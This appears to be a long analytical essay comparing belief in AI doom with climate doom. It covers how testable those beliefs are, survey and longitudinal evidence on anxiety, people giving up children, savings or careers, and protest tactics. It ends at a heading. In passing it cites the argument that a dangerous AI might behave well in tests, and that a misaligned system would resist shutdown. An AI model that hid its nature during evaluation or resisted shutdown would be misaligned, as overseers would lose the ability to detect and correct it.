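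Deception is the hard case in AI because, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a dangerous system might behave well in tests, good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. But a person's estimate of the danger before a test should equal the average of their possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. So if bad behaviour would raise the estimate, good behaviour has to lower it, at least a little. Someone who raises their estimate after a bad result but never lowers it after a good one is protecting a belief.

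One test is to ask people in advance what would make them less worried, and then see whether it does. Kokotajlo and Lifland pass a version of this test, since they moved their dates later when progress was slow. But their dates are for when AI will reach a certain ability, and those are easier to revise than a belief that such AI would be lethal. Critics of MIRI complain that it claims a deep understanding of intelligence but makes few distinctive predictions that anyone could check before the predicted catastrophe.

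Psychologists could also give two groups the same weak evidence, once as a plain list and once as a story of corruption, warning and ruin, and compare how convinced people were. If the story made no difference, the charge would be much weaker. A third test is to compare AI specialists from different cultures. If AI doom is mainly a version of the Christian apocalypse, specialists who grew up outside Christian cultures should find it less convincing. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which counts slightly against the theory, although AI researchers everywhere read many of the same papers.

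A reviewer of Cohn in The New York Review of Books observed that apocalyptic believers seldom study earlier movements like their own, and so aren't troubled that those movements always failed. AI doomers, by contrast, argue about failed prophecies at length, though they may still reason badly about them. Sceptics can ignore evidence just as easily if they take comfort in the belief that doomsayers have always been wrong. Dotson makes a similar point about critics who blame all the troubles of environmental politics on doomers.

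### An argument about double standards

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* (Ember, 2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the millenarian label fits AI doom discourse but not climate movements. Ember, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, apparently wrote it for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism (*Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming*). Ember was 95% confident that AI doom parallels religious narratives, but unsure how much this should count against it.

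The essay compares three groups. Some evangelical Christians predict the end from scripture and have always been wrong. Climate scientists use measurements, and their models have forecast warming well. AI researchers, according to Ember, have a history of hype. In 1973 a British report by James Lighthill found that most AI researchers were disappointed after 25 years of work. In 1981 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, which received $850 million and ended in 1992 "with a whimper". Ember concluded that Toby Ord was wrong to rank AI so far above climate change.

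A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that Ember was comparing different things. In both fields, many intermediate forecasts had come true, but no forecast of apocalypse had. Ember had compared climate science's successful temperature forecasts with AI's failures to build intelligent machines. It would have been fairer to compare temperature forecasts with forecasts of AI ability, and predictions of collapse with predictions of takeover. Climate science would still do much better in the first comparison because it has decades of measurements, but neither field has a trustworthy record of predicting collapse or takeover.

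The failed predictions Ember chose were also optimistic ones. The researchers Lighthill reviewed had promised useful machines too soon, rather than predicting doom. When another reader listed recent cases of AI advancing faster than expected, such as its 2016 victory at the board game Go, Ember accepted that these made the risk somewhat more credible. Later evidence supports the same conclusion, since Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated AI.

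Ember gave two reasons for treating the dangers of AI and climate change differently. AI futurism borrows particular religious images, such as a virtual heaven, and it predicts a single event, whereas climate change is a process. The first reason fairly describes Kurzweil's ideas, but the argument that a misaligned system would resist shutdown doesn't involve a heaven. The second doesn't account for scenarios in which people lose control to AI gradually. Ember's essay ends with one, in which companies slowly hand the economy to algorithms that optimize only for profit.

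Ember's double standard is clearest in a reply to a reader who said that most climate scientists don't predict human extinction. Ember attributed this largely to pressure not to seem alarmist, as Guenther does. If an AI doomer had explained away Yann LeCun's calm in the same way, Ember would presumably have taken it as a believer's defense of their faith.

A third reader asked whether the scientist who first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had measured the warming, was closer to a prophet. Ember replied that people were already worried about other damage to nature, which doesn't answer the question. A theory can be right before the evidence for it arrives. But by 1896 Svante Arrhenius had used the greenhouse theory to calculate how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for an AI takeover, so AI doomers can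 only partly claim that precedent.

Ember also wrote that AI could not be a higher priority than climate change until general AI existed. If people had applied that rule to climate change, they would have waited for warming to happen before trying to prevent it.

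## What does believing in doom do to people's mental health?

Even a well-founded belief in doom could harm the people who hold it. In surveys of tens of thousands of young people, many say climate change frightens them and disrupts their daily lives. Studies that follow people over time have found smaller effects, and they measured concern or distress rather than the belief that it is too late. Few studies have measured the effects of AI doom, and most of the evidence is testimony.

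### What young people say about the climate

Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. They reported that 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India. Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024), in *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, put similar questions to 15,793 Americans of the same age in 2023. Avaaz, which campaigns for action on climate change, paid for both surveys but took no part in analysing them.

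| Answer | Ten countries, 2021 | US, 2021 | US, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely worried | 59% | 46% | 58% |
| "Humanity is doomed" | 56% | 46% | 63% |
| "The future is frightening" | 75% | 68% | 76% |
| Feelings about climate change harm daily life | Over 45% | 26% | 38% |
| Climate change makes them feel optimistic | 31% | 24% | 29% |

Americans' apparent increase in gloom between 2021 and 2023 may reflect a change in scoring. In 2021 people could answer only yes, no or "prefer not to say" to the statement about doom. In 2023 they had five options, and Lewandowski and colleagues counted everyone who chose "moderately" or higher as agreeing. Someone who half agreed might have said no in 2021 but counted as agreeing in 2023.

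Both teams used online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for rewards. They did not reveal the subject in their invitations, which should have limited bias towards people already worried about the climate. But people who join such panels may differ from those who don't, especially in countries where many lack internet access.

The wording is a bigger problem. Ritchie's *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* reproduces the 2021 question, which began "Does climate change make you think that" and was followed by seven bleak statements. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to agree with statements a questionnaire offers them. But they reply that their respondents agreed less often with positive or neutral items elsewhere in the survey, so the respondents weren't just saying yes to everything.

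People who said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives were more likely to feel betrayed by governments, but they were also more likely to feel reassured by them. The two correlations were nearly the same, at 0.25 and 0.21. Differences between countries might explain this, or some people may have tended to give high answers regardless of the question.

People can agree that humanity is doomed without giving up. In the 2023 survey, 63% agreed and 73% said they were likely to vote for candidates who supported aggressive climate policies, so at least a third must have given both answers. Only 9% planned to do nothing. Many of these young people probably meant that humanity is in serious trouble, not that its doom is inevitable.

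### Worry is not a diagnosis

Hickman and colleagues write that climate anxiety is rational and "does not imply mental illness". Clinicians diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone worries excessively about many things, on most days for at least six months, and cannot control the worry. It must also cause real distress or disrupt their life, and it usually comes with symptoms such as tiredness or poor sleep. A student can be extremely worried about the climate and still sleep well, pass exams and enjoy seeing friends.

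Neither survey included a standard psychiatric questionnaire, so neither can show how many respondents were ill. Results also vary widely with the sample and the question. In *Canadian adolescents’ perceptions of how climate change is impacting their mental health* (2025), 36% said climate change affected their mental health, but an earlier Canadian survey of people aged 16 to 25 put the figure at almost 78%. According to a *Scoping review* (2026) of research on young people, some researchers treat "climate anxiety" and "eco-anxiety" as the same thing and others do not.

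*Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change* (2026) reports levels of climate anxiety and general anxiety in a nationally representative sample of 1,006 young Dutch adults. Their median score was 11 for climate anxiety and 25 for general anxiety. People who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other. Fear about the climate might make people more anxious in general, or anxious people might worry more about the climate, as they do about much else.

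### Following people over time

A survey taken once cannot separate these explanations. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) uses data from a study that has followed children born around Bristol in the early 1990s. When participants were about 30, they said how concerned they were about climate change. One to two years later, they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing.

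Among 5,146 people, the researchers found little evidence that concern about the climate led to worse mental health, after adjusting for factors including earlier mental health, personality, income and the parents' own depression and anxiety. It made no clear difference whether people took action or believed that their actions mattered. Independent reviewers approved the plan before the researchers had access to the mental health data, so the researchers could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. But only about 420 participants had complete data, so the result depends partly on how the researchers handled the gaps. They also warn that it applies to concern, which is milder than climate anxiety.

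Stronger climate distress may worsen depression and stress. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 323 Australians aged about 20 in 2020 and again in 2021, scoring their climate distress from 0 to 36. Each extra point was associated with a 0.11-point higher score on a depression scale of 0 to 42, and a similar difference on a stress scale. The gap between no distress and maximum distress would therefore correspond to about four points on the depression scale, enough to take someone from the top of the normal range to the top of the mild range. Climate distress did not predict anxiety or poor sleep.

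Even that small effect is uncertain. The participants had just lived through Australia's worst wildfire season and were in the middle of the pandemic, and half already had at least moderate symptoms of depression. The two scales also overlap, because the climate questionnaire asks whether thinking about climate change makes people feel depressed, hopeless or stressed, and a depressed person might say yes about any subject. Gordon and colleagues found no sign that poor mental health led to later climate distress, but two surveys a year apart are weak evidence.

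### Action or withdrawal?

Psychologists use the word "eco-paralysis" for anxiety so intense that a person stops acting. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025) says this sometimes happens, but cites more research linking climate anxiety with action. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (2026) found that in Britain, concerned people and anxious people were both more likely to change their habits and to join in activism, whatever their age.

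The kind of anxiety matters, however. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* (2026) breaks a common anxiety scale into its parts. American students who scored high on "behavioral engagement" reported doing more for the environment, while distress and difficulty functioning predicted little. The engagement result is less informative because the questions ask about things like recycling, so both measures record students' own reports of similar behavior.

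The best attempt to follow activists is a British study, *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 151 environmental activists and volunteers and 90 other young people three times over a year. At six months, the activists and volunteers had become more distressed about the climate than the comparison group, but also more hopeful, with higher wellbeing. By 12 months, they scored lower than the comparison group for distress and impairment combined, mainly because climate change interfered less with their daily lives.

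Action may not have caused all of this, because participants chose for themselves whether to become activists, and nearly half had dropped out by the end. Those who burned out may have been the most likely to leave. The benefit is also suspiciously large. The activists and volunteers began about two points above the comparison group in wellbeing, and after adjusting for that difference, they gained almost six points more in six months. They were already active when the study began, so it is hard to see why action would suddenly have helped so much.

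Thompson and colleagues also held discussion groups, in which young people who weren't involved often described feeling powerless and avoiding the subject. One had wanted to do more for the environment but lost hope after hearing that 1.5 degrees was "the tipping point". This is only one case, but Kopp and colleagues feared this reaction when they criticised the phrase. Others lacked money or time, or didn't know what to do, so inactivity is not always a sign of despair.

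### What researchers have measured about AI

Fear about the climate's future is widespread among young people. Until 2026, fear that AI would end humanity was mostly confined to a small circle of researchers, forum readers and campaigners, many of whom thought about it at work every day. The wider public is now hearing more about it. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are bringing fears about AI to their therapists.

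Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) found that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it benefits if people believe such anxiety is common. The figure also doesn't show how many people fear extinction. Many are probably worried about their jobs, which concerned people more than extinction did in the Seismic Foundation's research.

Academic measures have the same limitation. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes a widely used scale of 21 statements about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, losing control through dependence on it, and finding humanoid machines scary. None of the statements is about human extinction, so someone who was sure that AI would kill everyone could get a low score if they liked using chatbots and felt secure at work.

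*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a questionnaire study of 300 people, reports that 96% feared death and 93% felt anxious about meaninglessness, and links this to the rapid progress of AI. But the first item, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", does not mention AI. People could have given the same answer before AI existed, so the results can't show that AI caused their fear.

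### Testimony from people who expect the worst

Most of what is known about AI safety workers' mental health comes from their own accounts. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes "a fair amount of burnout" seen during a summer at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where staff from many safety organisations work. This is credible, but burnout can come from long hours or insecure funding as well as from fear. In the forum debate *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, one participant argues that constant work on catastrophic risks can cause something like "vicarious trauma", the harm that people suffer from dealing with other people's disasters. Another compares the field with academia, where poor mental health is common even though few people work on catastrophic risks.

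After Eliezer Yudkowsky published his "Death With Dignity" post in 2022, a LessWrong reader wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked how to cope. The reader guessed that such ideas badly hurt 10 to 40% of AI researchers, but said some people seemed fine. An activist from the climate protest group Scientist Rebellion replied that suicidal depression had become a main threat to the movement's work, and that the group had responded with training and events, which the activist believed were helping. These accounts show that some people suffer severely, but not how many, because people who are coping well have less reason to write about it.

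*Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes a more diffuse feeling, which Torres calls an "existential mood". It spreads through a society when people take for granted certain answers about whether humanity can die out, how likely that is and how soon it might happen. The title is a political scientist's reply when Torres asked how he was. Torres argues that for most of Western history, nearly everyone assumed humanity was indestructible. In the 1850s physicists realised that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, and a sense of inevitable doom spread among intellectuals.

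Torres applies the idea to AI, but the remark about funerals dates from around 2017, before most people gave AI much thought, so it is not evidence about AI in particular. The Victorian example is more useful because those intellectuals were troubled by an end too distant to harm anyone they knew. This suggests that a belief about humanity's fate can sadden people who are in no danger themselves. But Torres's evidence comes from writers, who may have been gloomier than their neighbours.

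### Ways of coping, and whether they help

People worried about the climate can go to climate cafés, which are informal meetings to discuss it, or to grief circles like those of the Deep Adaptation Forum. Many young people want such conversations. In the 2023 American survey, 70% wanted others to talk openly about how climate change makes them feel, while seeing a mental health professional was among the least popular responses. Professionals often feel unprepared. A counsellor quoted in *‘There’s no helpline’* called climate change "an unknown land", though another interviewee who counselled young people said it wasn't coming up in sessions.

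Whether the groups help is a separate question. Thompson and colleagues say there is little evidence-based guidance on supporting distressed young people. *Children's Coping in Disasters* lists several ways of coping, such as taking action, playing down the threat, and acknowledging it while looking for reasons to hope, but the evidence for them comes mainly from interviews. Gordon and colleagues found that a person's usual style of coping did not predict climate distress once they controlled for other factors. Joining others in practical work has the strongest evidence so far. In the British study, about an eighth of the gain in wellbeing seemed to come from feeling more connected to other people.

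Advice for people worried about AI focuses more on what individuals can do. Thriveworks' therapists suggest keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and concentrating on human experiences. A LessWrong post, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, recommends limiting AI news, avoiding forums where people reinforce each other's fears, and confining worry to a set 15 to 30 minutes a day. Small trials have found that scheduled worry helps people with ordinary anxiety, but the trials did not include people who expected AI to kill them.

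The same post compares AI doomers to people with paranoia or obsessive-compulsive disorder but gives no data on how many have either condition. A commenter objected that AI could cause great suffering without killing everyone, so some worry is reasonable. A therapist can help without settling that argument. Someone who reads about AI until three every morning can stop without deciding that the danger is imaginary, and will probably judge the evidence better with more sleep.

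The advice to avoid other worried people conflicts with the climate movement's practice of bringing them together. Spending time with other worried people may be riskier in AI safety because the field is so small. Most people who attend a climate café can go back to friends and jobs unrelated to the climate, whereas an AI safety researcher's colleagues, friends and support group may be the same people. Some members of the community have warned that cults form this way, and the overlap is a good reason to find a therapist outside the field.

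## Do believers change their plans for children, savings and careers?

Someone who expects the world to end within a few decades has less reason to save for old age, and may hesitate to have a child. Researchers have studied climate worry and childbearing for years, and some have followed people long enough to count births. For AI, most of the evidence comes from a few researchers who have talked about their own lives.

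### Why BirthStrike ended

Blythe Pepino, a British singer then in her early thirties, wanted children with her partner. After reading the IPCC's 2018 report and attending an Extinction Rebellion seminar, she felt too afraid of the world they would live in to have them. She founded BirthStrike, whose members announced that they would not have children because of the ecological crisis. Hundreds of people, mostly women, joined within weeks, according to *Soll man dem Klima zuliebe weniger Kinder bekommen?* (Kolm-Djamei, 2026), a Swiss working paper on the movement.

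Pepino hoped the announcement would shock governments into acting, and that she might then be able to change her mind. The strike was therefore less fatalistic than it sounded, because demanding action makes little sense if collapse is inevitable.

Many people assumed that the strikers wanted to cut emissions by having fewer babies, as some environmentalists advocate. The World Economic Forum (2019) contrasts Pepino with campaigners such as Verena Brunschweiger, who think it irresponsible to add to a growing population. They can point to a 2017 estimate that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 2.4 tonnes for living without a car. But that estimate attributes to parents a share of all their descendants' emissions and assumes that emissions per person never fall, so the saving is smaller if countries cut emissions.

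Someone who becomes convinced that society will collapse has more reason to fear for a child, but less reason to worry about the carbon footprint of having one, because any great-grandchildren would have little fuel to burn. The footprint argument is most persuasive to people who expect high consumption to continue, which is nearly the opposite of what doomists expect.

In *BABIES DON'T PRODUCE EMISSIONS, OUR SYSTEMS DO*, Pepino insisted that BirthStrike was not campaigning for a smaller population, and blamed the richest tenth of humanity for the climate crisis. Journalists still kept bringing up fertility rates and pairing her with population campaigners, according to McMullen's *'Too afraid to have kids'*, which draws on interviews with Pepino and other activists. On Fox News in March 2019, the host Tucker Carlson suggested that Pepino was in effect proposing collective suicide, then advised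 her to have children.

In August 2020, the founders decided to close the campaign. (McMullen dates the decision to 2021, but Monbiot's *Population Panic* reported it in 2020.) They said they had underestimated overpopulation as "a growing form of climate breakdown denial". Monbiot explains that most population growth is among people who consume very little, so blaming it lets rich people avoid responsibility for their own consumption.

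Kolm-Djamei writes that many birth strikers wanted to reduce their footprint, but she counts Population Matters, a population charity, as part of the same movement. McMullen and her co-researcher analysed 164 testimonials on the websites of BirthStrike and similar groups, and found that every testimonial centred on how hard life would be for children born today. By the end of the campaign, Pepino had burned out. She later told McMullen she worried that it had mostly amplified the population argument, though she thought it had given struggling people a sense of community.

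### Do climate worries reduce births?

A 2020 survey of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45, by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and Kit Ling Leong, also found that fear for the child was the more common worry. About 60% were very or extremely concerned about a child's carbon footprint, and 96.5% were that concerned about what a child would live through. One mother had decided against a third child after reading about carbon footprints. A father was furious at the idea that he should give up having a family because political and economic leaders had failed.

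These percentages don't describe Americans in general. Climate activists and organisations advertised the survey on social media, and Schneider-Mayerson and Leong accepted only people who were alarmed about the climate and already connected it with having children. The 35% who had firmly decided against children didn't get the two questions about concern, so the 96.5% describes parents and people who might still become parents.

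In polls of representative samples, most people who expect to remain childless don't cite climate change as a major reason. Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024) reports that 47% of childless Americans under 50 thought they were unlikely to have children, up from 37% in 2018. In Pew Research Center's *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children*, 57% of those unlikely to have children gave not wanting them as a major reason, and 36% said they couldn't afford them. The environment, including climate change, was a major reason for 26%, or about 12% of all childless adults under 50.

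Three years earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing share of childless adults in U.S. don’t expect to ever have children*, only 5% of those who gave some reason other than not wanting children had cited the environment, or about 1% of all childless adults under 50. The twelvefold difference is probably due at least partly to the later poll's format, which let people call several things major reasons, so someone who had never wanted children could also mention the climate. Neither poll shows how many would have had children if the climate were stable.

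In Hickman and colleagues' ten-country survey, 40% of the young people agreed that they were hesitant to have children. Kolm-Djamei reports that they did not want children, or more children, because of the climate, but being hesitant is different from having decided.

Researchers have to follow people for years to learn whether worry changes what they do. In *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024) followed 1,972 childless people in Britain for six years, starting in 2012–14. After adjusting for age, income, marriage, mental health and other factors, they estimated that the least green people were about one and a half times as likely to become parents as the greenest.

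That is a large difference, but it is between the two ends of a scale, and most people fall in between. The scale was also based mainly on habits, such as switching off lights and taking fewer flights. Powdthavee and colleagues acknowledge that people who value independence and self-expression may be both greener and less interested in having children, in which case environmentalism would not be the cause.

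A longer German study, *Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025), found much less. It used yearly measurements of environmental concern from 1984 to 2020 for people born between 1965 and 2000. Overall, it found no significant link between concern and whether or when people became parents. Among older participants, however, those who were more worried were less likely to have children. If climate fear had recently begun to reduce births, one would expect to see this pattern among younger participants instead, although the youngest were only about 20 when the data ended.

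*Climate change narratives and first births in the UK* (Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy exposure to climate news was associated with fewer first births, but only among people with strong environmental attitudes. The level of long-term risk people saw in climate change made no significant difference, which counts against the theory that fear for the child's future explains the pattern.

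Studies of what people intend give more consistent results. Population Connection's *How is climate change affecting family size decisions?* cites a review in which 12 of 13 studies linked stronger environmental concern with less desire for children. (Population Connection is an American group that campaigns to limit population growth.) Population Europe describes the same link in Finland, Estonia and, more weakly, Sweden, mainly among childless people who want no children. But the Institute for Futures Studies' *Swedes worry about the environmental consequences of childbearing* reports no clear connection between Swedes' concerns and their actual decisions. This may be because some people who would have stayed childless anyway now give the climate as a reason. These studies also measured general concern, which is much more common than the belief that collapse is inevitable, so they could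 easily miss a strong effect on a few thousand doomers.

### Children and AI

So far, the only evidence on AI and childbearing is personal testimony. One parent in the AI safety community wrote that the couple had put off having a second child, which both badly wanted, since 2020, when the parent came to expect advanced AI much sooner. The parent was also spending two thirds of the time in San Francisco for work, away from their family in Boston.

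Business Insider's 2025 feature *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker* describes an AI researcher it calls Henry, who avoids romantic relationships. Its Chinese translation, Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), reports that he does this to devote himself entirely to preventing a catastrophe. If the next few years decide everything, a relationship or a baby takes time away from the work that might save everyone.

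Believers also fear different things for a child. A climate doomer imagines a child growing up amid hunger and violence, while someone who expects a sudden AI takeover may imagine a happy child who dies at eight, along with everyone else. Whether to start a short, good life is a different moral question from whether to start a long, hard one, and people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about the answer.

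### Who has stopped saving?

Nate Soares still has the retirement account he opened when he worked at Google, but he has paid nothing into it for about ten years, Gioino reports. Soares thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, "if we're around".

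Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. Huxiu quotes him as saying he plans to have less money each year, which he can afford because he owns valuable shares from his time at OpenAI. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has also stopped saving for retirement. He finds it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he is 60, because he expects the world to be so different by then.

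Bricken and Hendrycks both expect AI to transform the economy so thoroughly that a pension may be pointless even if humanity survives. Some technology entrepreneurs draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecast, and told Business Insider that they had only a few years to get rich before AI made human work almost worthless. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who doubts the grander predictions, has increased his savings because AI makes the future harder to predict.

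On 18 November 2026, Annapurna (2026) posted the question *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong. The first two people to reply both argued against stopping. One thought that anyone who feared a permanent underclass had a reason to save more. The other pointed out that a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20% chance of surviving, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them. Both arguments are good, but two replies can't show what the community does.

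Pollsters have asked much less about how climate change affects people's savings than about how it affects their plans for children. The climate doomers who have described their plans tend to spend money on preparation, like the engineer who moved from Bedfordshire to Scotland. This fits their forecast, in which most people would survive the early stages of a collapse and still need something to live on, but might trust land and tools more than a pension fund.

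### When does it make sense not to save?

A 50% chance of death within ten years is equivalent to about 6.7% a year, since 0.933^10 is about 0.5. If the danger continues at that rate, the chance that anyone is alive after 30 years is only 12.5%. If it ends after ten years, the chance is 50%. Two savers with the same P(doom) for the decade can therefore differ fourfold in how likely they think they are to need a pension in 30 years.

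Savings also grow. A dollar that earns 5% a year above inflation becomes $4.32 after 30 years. Whether it is worth saving depends on three numbers:

**value of saving a dollar = chance of surviving × growth × worth of a dollar then**

The last term compares how useful a dollar will be to the saver in retirement with how useful it would be today. The table sets this term at 1 and ignores ordinary causes of death.

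| Risk from AI | Chance of surviving 30 years | Value of saving $1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $4.32 |
| 10% in ten years, then none | 90% | $3.89 |
| 50% in ten years, then none | 50% | $2.16 |
| 50% in every ten years | 12.5% | $0.54 |

Saving is better than spending in every row but the last, and even there a dollar-for-dollar employer match would raise the value to $1.08. Americans can also withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA, a retirement account that holds already-taxed income, at any time without a penalty. Someone who thinks the world may end in 2030 can therefore save in one and still spend those contributions in 2029.

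In September, a columnist asked in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) whether to invest in a pension. If the danger ends in 2030, the answer is clearly yes. If a 10% risk recurs every four years, the chance of surviving 30 years falls to about 45%, but each dollar saved is still worth almost two.

Soares's theory fits the third row of the table better than the fourth. He expects one decisive event, the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can control. If people survive it, much of the danger should be over. The risk would continue year after year only if governments kept delaying superintelligence without making it safe, which is possible but not what he predicts by default.

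So even a 50% chance of extinction doesn't by itself justify giving up on a pension. The saver also has to believe that money will matter much less in the futures where people survive. In the third row, a retirement dollar would have to be worth less than about 46 cents today. That might happen if AI made everyone rich and governments shared the wealth. But if AI took most jobs and its owners kept the profits, savings would matter more than they do now.

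Suppose a believer stops saving at 28, decides at 38 that they were wrong, and then saves the same amount every year until 65. At 5% annual growth, they end up with about 46% less than if they had never stopped. Kokotajlo's shares protect him from this loss, but a junior researcher who copied him would not have them.

### Leaving a job

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep the shares.

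Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation in September 2026 drew much attention, contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead. Coxon resigned anyway, and Soares now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored the suggestion. Some people leave before their careers begin, such as Alice Blair, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took permanent leave. She told *Forbes* in 2025 that one reason was the fear of not living long enough to graduate.

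Holly Elmore's work running PauseAI's American branch contributed to her divorce. She told Business Insider that she could not have continued it if she had stayed married. Her former husband, Ronny Fernandez, also thinks AI may well kill nearly everyone, but he objected to treating the AI companies as political enemies. Elmore says her convictions have put her priorities in order, and that she likes living that way.

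People who left other careers for climate activism, such as the former banker Andrew Medhurst, often describe the change with similar satisfaction. Pepino's mixed feelings show that not everyone is wholly satisfied, but she spoke to researchers who had sought her out. People who regret leaving a good job may prefer not to discuss it, so learning how common regret is would require following everyone who made such a change.

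### Do sacrifices show sincerity?

*AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, suggests that a person who truly expects superintelligence soon should probably build a bunker, quit their job and join the cause. By that standard, few people in the industry are true believers. Qureshi introduces an interview with a writer who has talked at length to researchers at the leading laboratories. The researchers acknowledge the risks but keep building. Their reasons include optimism, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and fear of ending up in a permanent underclass.

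Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, thinks these researchers' fear is real and that outsiders who look for a hidden motive will misunderstand them. He is probably right about many of them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should still expect to need a pension, and may believe that a careful person does more good inside a laboratory than outside it. That belief is convenient for anyone with a large salary, but it can still be sincere.

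A sacrifice is good evidence of belief when a person without the belief would be unlikely to make it. Putting off a child whom both parents want is therefore strong evidence, and so was Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. Spending one's savings is weaker evidence, since many people who don't expect the world to end also enjoy doing it. Soares's choice not to pay into a pension falls in between, because it could cost him a lot of money but also makes his warning more memorable in interviews.

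A sacrifice can also make a belief harder to give up because, as Festinger's theory of failed prophecy implies, admitting the mistake would mean admitting that the loss had been for nothing. Thorstad sees a related danger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where clever people with similar opinions live and work together and read the same forums. He thinks people there who become immersed in an extreme view of AI often struggle to get out of it. Money can also make the opposite belief harder to give up, since a researcher with valuable shares in an AI company has a reason to believe that its products are safe.

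Commitment doesn't always prevent people from changing their minds. Kokotajlo had already stopped saving and left OpenAI when slow AI progress led him to move his forecasts later. Pepino gave up a campaign she had built around her own life when she decided it was doing harm. Neither abandoned the underlying fear, which would have been stronger evidence that committed people can change their minds.

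Some choices are also easier to reverse than others. Kokotajlo can start saving again, and Coxon can probably find another job, but a woman who decides at 45 that she was wrong about the future may no longer be able to have a child.

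## Which protest tactics did AI campaigners take from the climate movement, and do they work?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have turned to protest, and a few of them learned how in the climate movement. The clearest case is Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike for two weeks in April 2022 outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Florida, to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to defend abortion rights, and said in a video from the top that "civil resistance works", according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). By 2025 he was refusing food outside Anthropic's headquarters, and he is now the best-known activist in Stop AI.

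Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who told AI safety advocates in 2023 to copy what worked for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI's American branch, began his career in environmental policy, where he learned not to trust an industry's account of itself. He thinks some AI safety people still make the mistake of doing so when they treat certain AI companies as the good ones.

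Some of the tactics that AI campaigners share with climate activists have other sources. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that his model was Gandhi. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, has been studying the campaign against the slave trade. Climate activists had themselves copied the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement.

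### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

| Group | Typical methods | Attitude to breaking the law | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Rallies, leaflets, lobbying | Forbids it | Governments and AI companies |
| Stop AI | Blockades, hunger strikes | Accepts arrest, rejects violence | AI companies |
| Extinction Rebellion | Marches, blocked roads, some broken windows | Accepts arrest, rejects violence | Governments, banks, newspapers |
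| Just Stop Oil | Blocked motorways, paint on famous objects | Accepts arrest, rejects violence | Whatever would make headlines |

Extinction Rebellion wanted its members to get arrested. In April 2019 thousands of them sat down in central London, and police made more than 1,100 arrests. The organisers hoped to make the protest too large and too sympathetic for the government to ignore. Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022, relied on small teams willing to do outrageous things. Two of its supporters cut through the fence at Stansted Airport and sprayed paint on private jets because Taylor Swift's plane had just landed. One told the court that they wanted "the punchiest headlines", according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentencing Remarks R v Kowalski MacDonald* (2025).

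By the time Stop AI started chaining doors shut, Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil were moving away from disruption. Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would stop relying on disruptive tactics, and Just Stop Oil gave up street protests in spring 2025. PauseAI's methods are closer to those of an older environmental charity such as Friends of the Earth.

### Marches

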